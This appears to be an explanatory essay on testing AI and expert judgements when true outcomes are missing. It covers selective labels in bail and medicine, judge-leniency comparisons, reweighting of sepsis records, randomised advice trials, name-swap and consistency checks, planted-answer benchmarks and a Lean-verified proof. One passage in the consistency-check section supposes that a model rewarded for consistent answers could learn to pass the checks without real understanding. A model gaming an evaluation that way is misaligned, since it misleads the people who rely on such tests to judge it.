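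Outcomes also can't settle how to weigh a treatment's benefits against its harms. Over many patients, they can show whether a doctor's 40% estimates of infection were accurate, but not whether a 40% chance was enough to justify treatment.

Outcomes are most useful when they arrive soon, happen often and have few other causes. A forecast of tomorrow's rain meets all three conditions. Whether a medical school chose the right applicants meets none of them, since a doctor's career lasts decades and depends on much besides the interview. For other tasks, no later event will show whether a judgement was right, such as whether an answer about the news was politically neutral or whether a dog's behaviour broke the rules of an apartment building. The radiologists who wanted to check a bone-age tool had a similar difficulty. A child's actual age is on record, but bone age is supposed to differ from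 it when the child is growing unusually fast or slowly. Nothing that happens to the child later will show what the bone age was on the day of the X-ray.

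## Counterfactual tests and answers known in advance

Some outcomes are missing because of the decisions that a model is supposed to improve. If a judge jails a defendant until trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have committed a crime while free. If a doctor sends someone home without testing for a heart attack, no test result will show that the doctor was wrong.

Researchers deal with such gaps through two quite different procedures, both called counterfactual tests. In one, they estimate what would have happened if the judge or doctor had decided differently. In the other, they change a detail of the case, such as an applicant's name, and check whether the model's answer changes. Researchers can also build a case themselves, so that they know the right answer before anyone else sees the case.

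### Outcomes that only one decision reveals

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named the problem of missing outcomes in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Labels are selective when outcomes are recorded only for cases in which the expert made a particular decision. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the problem as a graduate student advising a company that made small loans. Repayment records showed whether an officer was right to approve a loan that the model would have refused, but there were no such records for loans that an officer had refused and the model would have approved.

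A model can look right because of these gaps. Suppose 200 young defendants have no criminal record and identical-looking files. The files don't mention gangs, but in court the judge notices signs that 100 of the defendants are involved with one, and jails those 100.

| | Released by the judge | Jailed by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Would commit a crime if released | 10 | 50 |
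| Crimes on record | 10 | None, since they were in jail |
| Model's forecast | 10% | 10% |

A model trained on the released defendants learns that people with such files have a 10% risk, and a held-out test on other released defendants gives the same figure. The true risk for the whole group is 30%, but the test can't show this because it excludes the jailed defendants, 50 of whom would have committed crimes if released. If the court released all 200 on the model's advice, they would commit 60 crimes instead of 10.

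The judge might instead have jailed the second hundred out of prejudice, though they were no more dangerous than the first. The court's records would look the same either way, and adding more defendants wouldn't help distinguish the two cases. Lenders have the same difficulty. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports research showing that testing credit models only on approved applicants misrepresents their accuracy for everyone who applies.

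One possible solution is to fill in the missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 patients in hospital after a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, doctors limited life support, or another fatal problem such as organ failure intervened, before anyone could see whether the patient would recover consciousness. Earlier researchers often recorded such patients as having had no chance of recovery. A model trained on those labels largely learns to predict when doctors will limit life support, and it looks accurate when it predicts a death that resulted from the doctors' pessimism.

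Shen and colleagues used expert guesses instead. Three to five experts read each patient's case summary and estimated the chance of recovery if treatment had continued. Some models ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well but gave quite different forecasts for the others, a difference that would not have shown up in a test on known outcomes alone. When the researchers brought their own model closer to the experts' guesses, it generally became less accurate on the known outcomes. The experts may have been wrong, or the two groups of patients may really have differed, and it's impossible to tell which from the data.

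Shen and colleagues call the guesses imperfect signals of what experts believe. Scoring a model against them is therefore an agreement test and has the same weaknesses as any other. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes using experts' consistency to make up for some missing outcomes, which also relies on their agreement. If doctors consistently give up too early on a certain kind of patient, their consistency will make the mistake look correct.

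### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Some decision makers are stricter than others, which can reveal some of the missing outcomes. If a court assigns cases to judges almost at random, a lenient judge will release some people like those a strict judge would have jailed, and the court will then learn what they do.

Suppose a strict and a lenient judge each receive 1,000 similar defendants. The strict judge releases 800 and the lenient one 900. Researchers use the model to pick the 100 defendants with the highest predicted risk from the lenient judge's 900 releases. They then ask what would have happened if the court had jailed those 100 as well.

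| | Strict judge | Lenient judge | Lenient judge, then the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants released | 800 | 900 | 800 |
| Crimes by those released | 152 | 180 | 120 |

Of the 100 people the model picked, 60 had committed a crime, so jailing them would have left 120 crimes. The strict judge released the same number of people, who committed 152 crimes, so the model's choices would have prevented about a fifth of those crimes. Nobody had to guess an outcome, because the lenient judge released everyone in the last column.

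The comparison assumes that the two judges received similar defendants and that the lenient judge was no better than the strict one at noticing dangers the files leave out. The second assumption matters because the last column benefits from the 100 people the lenient judge had already jailed. If that judge was unusually perceptive, part of the improvement is due to the judge rather than the model. The method also can't test a model that would release more than 90% of defendants, or one that would free people whom even the lenient judge jailed.

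*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) uses this kind of evidence to compare an algorithm with judges in New York City. In one simulation, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. All types of crime fell, including violent crime, and racial disparities could fall too.

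These figures are for an algorithm that chooses among all defendants, so it would release some people whom the judges had jailed. For those people, the simulation has to substitute the outcomes of released defendants with similar files. If judges see signs of danger that are not in the file, as in the example of the 200 young defendants, the substituted outcomes will be too favourable. Kleinberg and colleagues used the differences between judges to check how much of the result this could explain, and still found large gains. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats this situation more strictly and, without further assumptions, gives only a range of possible answers.

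Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied emergency doctors' decisions to test for heart attacks. They modeled each patient's risk and looked for cases where testing didn't match it. Doctors tested many patients with low predicted risk, who gained nothing from the tests. Doctors also left many high-risk patients untested, and some of those patients went on to have serious heart problems or die.

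Researchers can learn more from an untested patient than from a jailed defendant, because they can observe whether the patient falls ill or dies after going home. But a high death rate among untested patients doesn't prove that testing would have saved them, since doctors may have skipped the test for patients who were too frail for treatment. To check this, Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared shifts on which staff tested many patients with shifts on which they tested few.

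Imagine that 1,000 high-risk patients arrive on low-testing shifts and another 1,000 on high-testing shifts. Staff on the low-testing shifts test 200 of them, and 60 of the 1,000 die within a year. Staff on the high-testing shifts test 500, and 45 die. The extra 300 tests would then have prevented 15 deaths, or one for every 20 tests. If low-risk patients died equally often on both kinds of shift, the extra tests would have prevented no deaths among them. The study's real comparison supported both of its findings, that doctors tested too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones.

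Patients seldom choose when to have chest pain, so it is reasonable to treat their arrival on a particular shift as close to random. But the shifts may differ in more than testing. Doctors who order more tests may also examine patients more carefully or admit more of them to hospital, and the calculation would include the effects of that care in the estimated effect of testing.

### A treatment policy judged on old records

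Estimates become much more fragile when a model recommends a long series of decisions. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (Komorowski and colleagues, 2018) describes a well-known example, a program that recommends how much fluid and how much blood-pressure-raising medication to give a patient with sepsis.

*Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) summarises how the program works. The program sorts patients into 750 states according to their vital signs and test results. Every four hours, it chooses one of 25 combinations of doses based on the patient's state. The developers scored each past patient 100 for surviving or −100 for dying, and the program worked out which doses led to the highest expected score.

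The team evaluated these choices without treating anyone, by reweighting old records. In its basic form, this method estimates the policy's value as

V = (1/N) × (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_N R_N)

Here N is the number of patients, R is a patient's score and w is the patient's weight. For each dose the patient received, researchers divide the probability that the program would have chosen it by the probability that doctors would have. They multiply these ratios over the whole stay to get the weight, so patients whose treatment resembled the program's advice count for more. If the program recommends only one dose at each decision, any patient who ever received a different dose has a weight of zero.

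Three days of treatment contain 18 decisions. If doctors chose the recommended dose half the time at each decision, only about one patient in 262,000 would match the program on all 18. The estimate for even a very large hospital database could depend on a few patients. Komorowski's team used a version that rescales the weights, which *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes as accepting some bias in exchange for more stable results. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) tried four modern versions of the method on sepsis records and judged such estimates unreliable there.

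A dangerous policy can score well. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* gives the example of a policy that never treats critically ill patients. Doctors almost always treat such patients, so hardly any records match the policy's advice. Patients who died after treatment get weights near zero, so most of the bad outcomes disappear from the estimate.

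A 2019 critique described in *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) suggested that such programs may learn to recommend harmful treatments for the sickest patients. Many of these patients die, so common treatments have poor results in this group. A rare treatment can look much better if a few patients who received it happened to survive.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski's team replied to critics that there was no indication that the program favoured the least sick patients. But the team accepted that where the program and the doctors differ, "little inference can be drawn" about which was right. That is a serious limitation, since a hospital would buy the program for those cases.

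The 2018 paper also reported that patients were least likely to die when their doctors had given the doses that the program recommended. This is encouraging, but differences in how sick the patients were could also explain it. Suppose that doctors' doses match the program's for 80% of mild cases and 30% of severe ones, and that 5% of mild and 40% of severe patients die whatever the dose. With equal numbers of mild and severe cases, about 15% of the patients whose doses matched would die, compared with 32% of the others, even though the doses made no difference.

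Researchers still lack a good reference for judging AI treatment advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested how AI advice affects critical care physicians. It assessed the advice using an estimate from past records and defined the best treatment for each case as the one experts had rated highest.

### Randomising the advice

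A randomised trial allows a fair comparison of decisions even when some outcomes stay hidden. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score that American courts use in bail decisions. The PSA uses age and eight or so facts about criminal history to rate a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime or committing a new violent one. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge saw the score and its recommendation in a randomly chosen part of the hearings and decided the rest without them.

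Randomisation should give the two groups about the same number of people who would miss court if released. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants and the judge releases 700 in both. If 140 of those released without the score miss court, but only 120 of those released with it do, then in the second group the judge must have held 20 more people who would have missed court. The judge held 300 people in each group, so 20 fewer were held needlessly in the second. The score has prevented 40 mistakes, and we can work this out without knowing what any particular detained defendant would have done.

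In the real trial, the judge agreed with the recommendation about six percentage points more often after seeing it, but made about as many mistakes as before. In *Man and machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed research on AI in bail, sentencing and parole decisions and found that these tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked how well the PSA would have done without a judge. This is harder to answer because the PSA would have released some people the judge required to post cash bail. The table shows the 943 hearings in which the judge did not see the score.

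| | PSA recommends release without cash bail | PSA recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge releases without cash bail** | 510 | 195 |
| **Judge demands cash bail** | 89 | 149 |

Missing outcomes don't always prevent a conclusion. As D'Amour explains for this kind of comparison, only the 89 cases in the bottom left leave doubt about whether the PSA or the judge was right. The court can see what the 195 people in the top right did after the judge released them. If 20% of them missed court, the PSA was right about 39 and wrong about 156, so it made 117 more mistakes than the judge. Even if it was right about all 89 uncertain cases, it would still have made 28 more mistakes than the judge overall.

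The 20% is invented, but Ben-Michael and colleagues got the same kind of result with the real outcomes. The PSA alone did significantly worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes. A language model they tested also did worse than the judge.

This seems to contradict the New York study, but Kleinberg and colleagues built their algorithm from a large set of court records and compared it with judges at the same release rate. The PSA is a simple points system, and in Wisconsin a local formula turned its points into a recommendation. That formula recommended cash bail in 36% of the hearings in the table, while the judge demanded it in 25%. Many of its mistakes were therefore needless recommendations of bail, which may reflect where the county set the threshold more than how well the PSA ranks defendants.

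Judges elsewhere may also be worse at correcting an algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those overrides were no better than random. The study relied on the near-random assignment of cases to judges, so its result depends on more assumptions than a trial's would. A trial in one county, like the medical trials that follow patients' outcomes, gives a secure answer only about one tool and one set of people.

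### Swapping a name

The other kind of counterfactual test doesn't require outcome data. Collier used one at St George's when he had an applicant's sex and ethnicity changed and saw the score change.

Economists use the same idea to study employers. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 invented résumés. They randomly assigned each résumé a white-sounding or Black-sounding name, and those with white-sounding names received about 50% more calls from employers.

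Neither test required anyone to decide which applicants deserved an interview. If two applications differ only in a feature that should not matter, and a model accepts one and rejects the other, at least one of those decisions is wrong. Swapping such a feature could expose the preferences that the St George's program had copied from the selectors, however closely its decisions agreed with theirs.

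People still have to decide which features should not matter. A patient's surname should not affect an estimate of heart attack risk, but sex and age should, because a model that ignored them would be less accurate. A swap can also miss discrimination based on other details. Changing only the surname on a St George's application would have left the place of birth, which the program could still have used to infer the applicant's ethnicity.

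Language models complicate counterfactual tests further, because they may answer the same question differently each time. If a model changes its decision on 5% of applications when they are resubmitted unchanged, a change on 6% when the names are swapped is weak evidence of bias. Researchers need to submit each version several times and check whether the changes tend to favour one group.

### Answers that have to fit together

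A swap requires two answers to be the same, but other tests use questions whose answers must be related in a different way. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) developed this approach in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* to find mistakes in models that may be better than any available expert. They found contradictions in all three areas they tried. A chess program gave opposite assessments of equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get worse in some years, which a record can't do. An AI judge refused bail to a defendant but granted it after the researchers added a serious crime to the defendant's history.

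Contradictions put a lower limit on how often a model is wrong. Suppose developers ask a model 1,000 pairs of yes-or-no questions. The correct answers in each pair must match, but the model's answers differ in 100 pairs. One answer in each of those 100 pairs is wrong, so at least 100 of the 2,000 answers (5%) are wrong. The error rate could be much higher, because both answers could be wrong in any of the other 900 pairs. The test also doesn't show which answer in a contradictory pair is wrong.

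*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka and colleagues, 2024) uses the profit someone could guarantee by betting against a model as a measure of how inconsistent its probabilities are. In the paper's example, a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election. If it were willing to bet on those figures, it would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the first party wins and another 60 cents for a ticket on the second. Someone who sold it both tickets would collect $1.20, pay out at most $1 and make at least 20 cents whoever won. Models that were more consistent by this measure also tended to forecast the actual results more accurately.

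That correlation makes consistency useful for comparing forecasters before the predicted events happen. But the correlation comes from models that had not been trained to pass these checks. A model rewarded for consistent answers could learn to give them without learning anything about elections.

Errors that a whole profession shares are often consistent. A radiology model that has learned to ignore a faint shadow will probably also ignore it in a mirrored or slightly darker copy of the image. A doctor who believes that antibiotics cure viral infections can apply that belief consistently to every patient. Consistency checks are therefore good at finding careless or unstable judgements, but they tend to miss the errors that a model is most likely to inherit from experts who agree with one another.

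### Cases built with a known answer

To find consistent errors, a test needs an answer that comes from neither the experts nor the model. One way to get one is to alter the material so that the answer is known in advance. Researchers removed facts from medical notes, so they knew which version was worse and could show how often AI judges failed to notice.

In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) added a picture of a gorilla to a chest scan that 24 radiologists were searching for lung nodules. Twenty of them did not report the gorilla, so a panel vote would have recorded the scan as not containing one.

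Researchers can simulate whole patients too. Badano and colleagues (2018) used 2,986 computer-generated patients to compare two kinds of breast imaging, and a program read the images. Because the researchers had placed the tumours themselves, they didn't need biopsies or years of follow-up to know which patients had them.

Simulated tumours are usually based on tumours that doctors have already recognised. If radiologists overlook a certain kind of cancer, the simulation's designers may leave it out, and a model with the same blind spot will do well on the test. If a model fails to find a planted case, that proves it misses something. But how well the test predicts the model's performance on real patients depends on whether the planted cases resemble real ones, and checking that requires real cases with a trustworthy reference.

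In *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues generated engineering problems instead of patients. Experts wrote 150 templates, each a short computer program that chooses realistic values, writes a question and calculates the answer and every intermediate result. The researchers produced 15 problems from each template and gave them to 11 language models.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 98.8% on final answers and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 98.7%. Repeating each template with new values revealed inconsistency that a single problem would have missed. The share of templates that a model solved on all 15 attempts ranged from 31% to 90%, although no model failed every attempt on more than five templates. The researchers also reworded 275 of the problems, which changed the scores of nine of the models by no more than five percentage points.

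Solutions with correct answers could still contain mistakes. A program rechecked the arithmetic the models showed and flagged a possible error in up to 23% of a model's correct answers. An expert reviewed 189 of these flags and confirmed 171 as real errors. Wrong principles were much harder to detect. Gull and colleagues planted 60 misstated rules in solutions that ended with the right answer. The automatic checks found none of them, and each of four AI judges identified at most about a third. Without the planted errors, a judge's failure to flag a mistake could have been taken as evidence that the solution was sound.

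A known answer can be wrong if the process that created it is flawed. An error in a template would reappear in every problem it produced, so three experts reviewed each template and worked through one of its problems by hand before seeing the solution. In the first round, a majority of experts rejected 15 of the 147 templates that a group of AI judges had passed. The researchers had also mixed in faulty templates, and every expert caught all of them. This shows that the experts were really checking, though it doesn't guarantee that the final templates are free of errors.

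### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes verify an answer without an answer key. Lean is a language for writing proofs in full detail, and its checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, or on whether any expert finds it convincing.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) reports that he found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines long, far more than a referee could read, but the Lean community certified it the next day after several independent checks (*Lean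 verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran separate computer checks and also confirmed a version of only 76,000 lines (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

This test is about as far from circular validation as possible. Claude learned a lot from human mathematicians, no doubt including some of their mistakes. If one of those mistakes had led to an invalid step in the proof, the checker would have rejected it, even if every mathematician made the same mistake.

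Human judgement is still needed to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ(s), which takes complex numbers and is closely connected to the primes. It can be written as:

If ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2, −4, −6 or another negative even number, then the real part of s is ½.

Someone has to check that the formal version defines ζ correctly and excludes the right numbers. A small change can make the statement far too easy to prove. For example, "every zero of ζ with a real part greater than 1 has a real part of ½" sounds similar, but it is true only because no such zeros exist, and Lean would accept a short proof of it. People also need to check that the proof doesn't assume its conclusion, but Lean can list every unproved assumption it relies on.

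This was manageable for the Riemann hypothesis because the statement and its definitions are short compared with the proof, and mathematicians have agreed for more than a century on what they should contain. In most expert work, the definition is the hard part. A computer can apply the organ failure score for sepsis to a patient's blood tests without error, but doctors still have to judge whether everyone who meets the threshold has the illness they are trying to treat.
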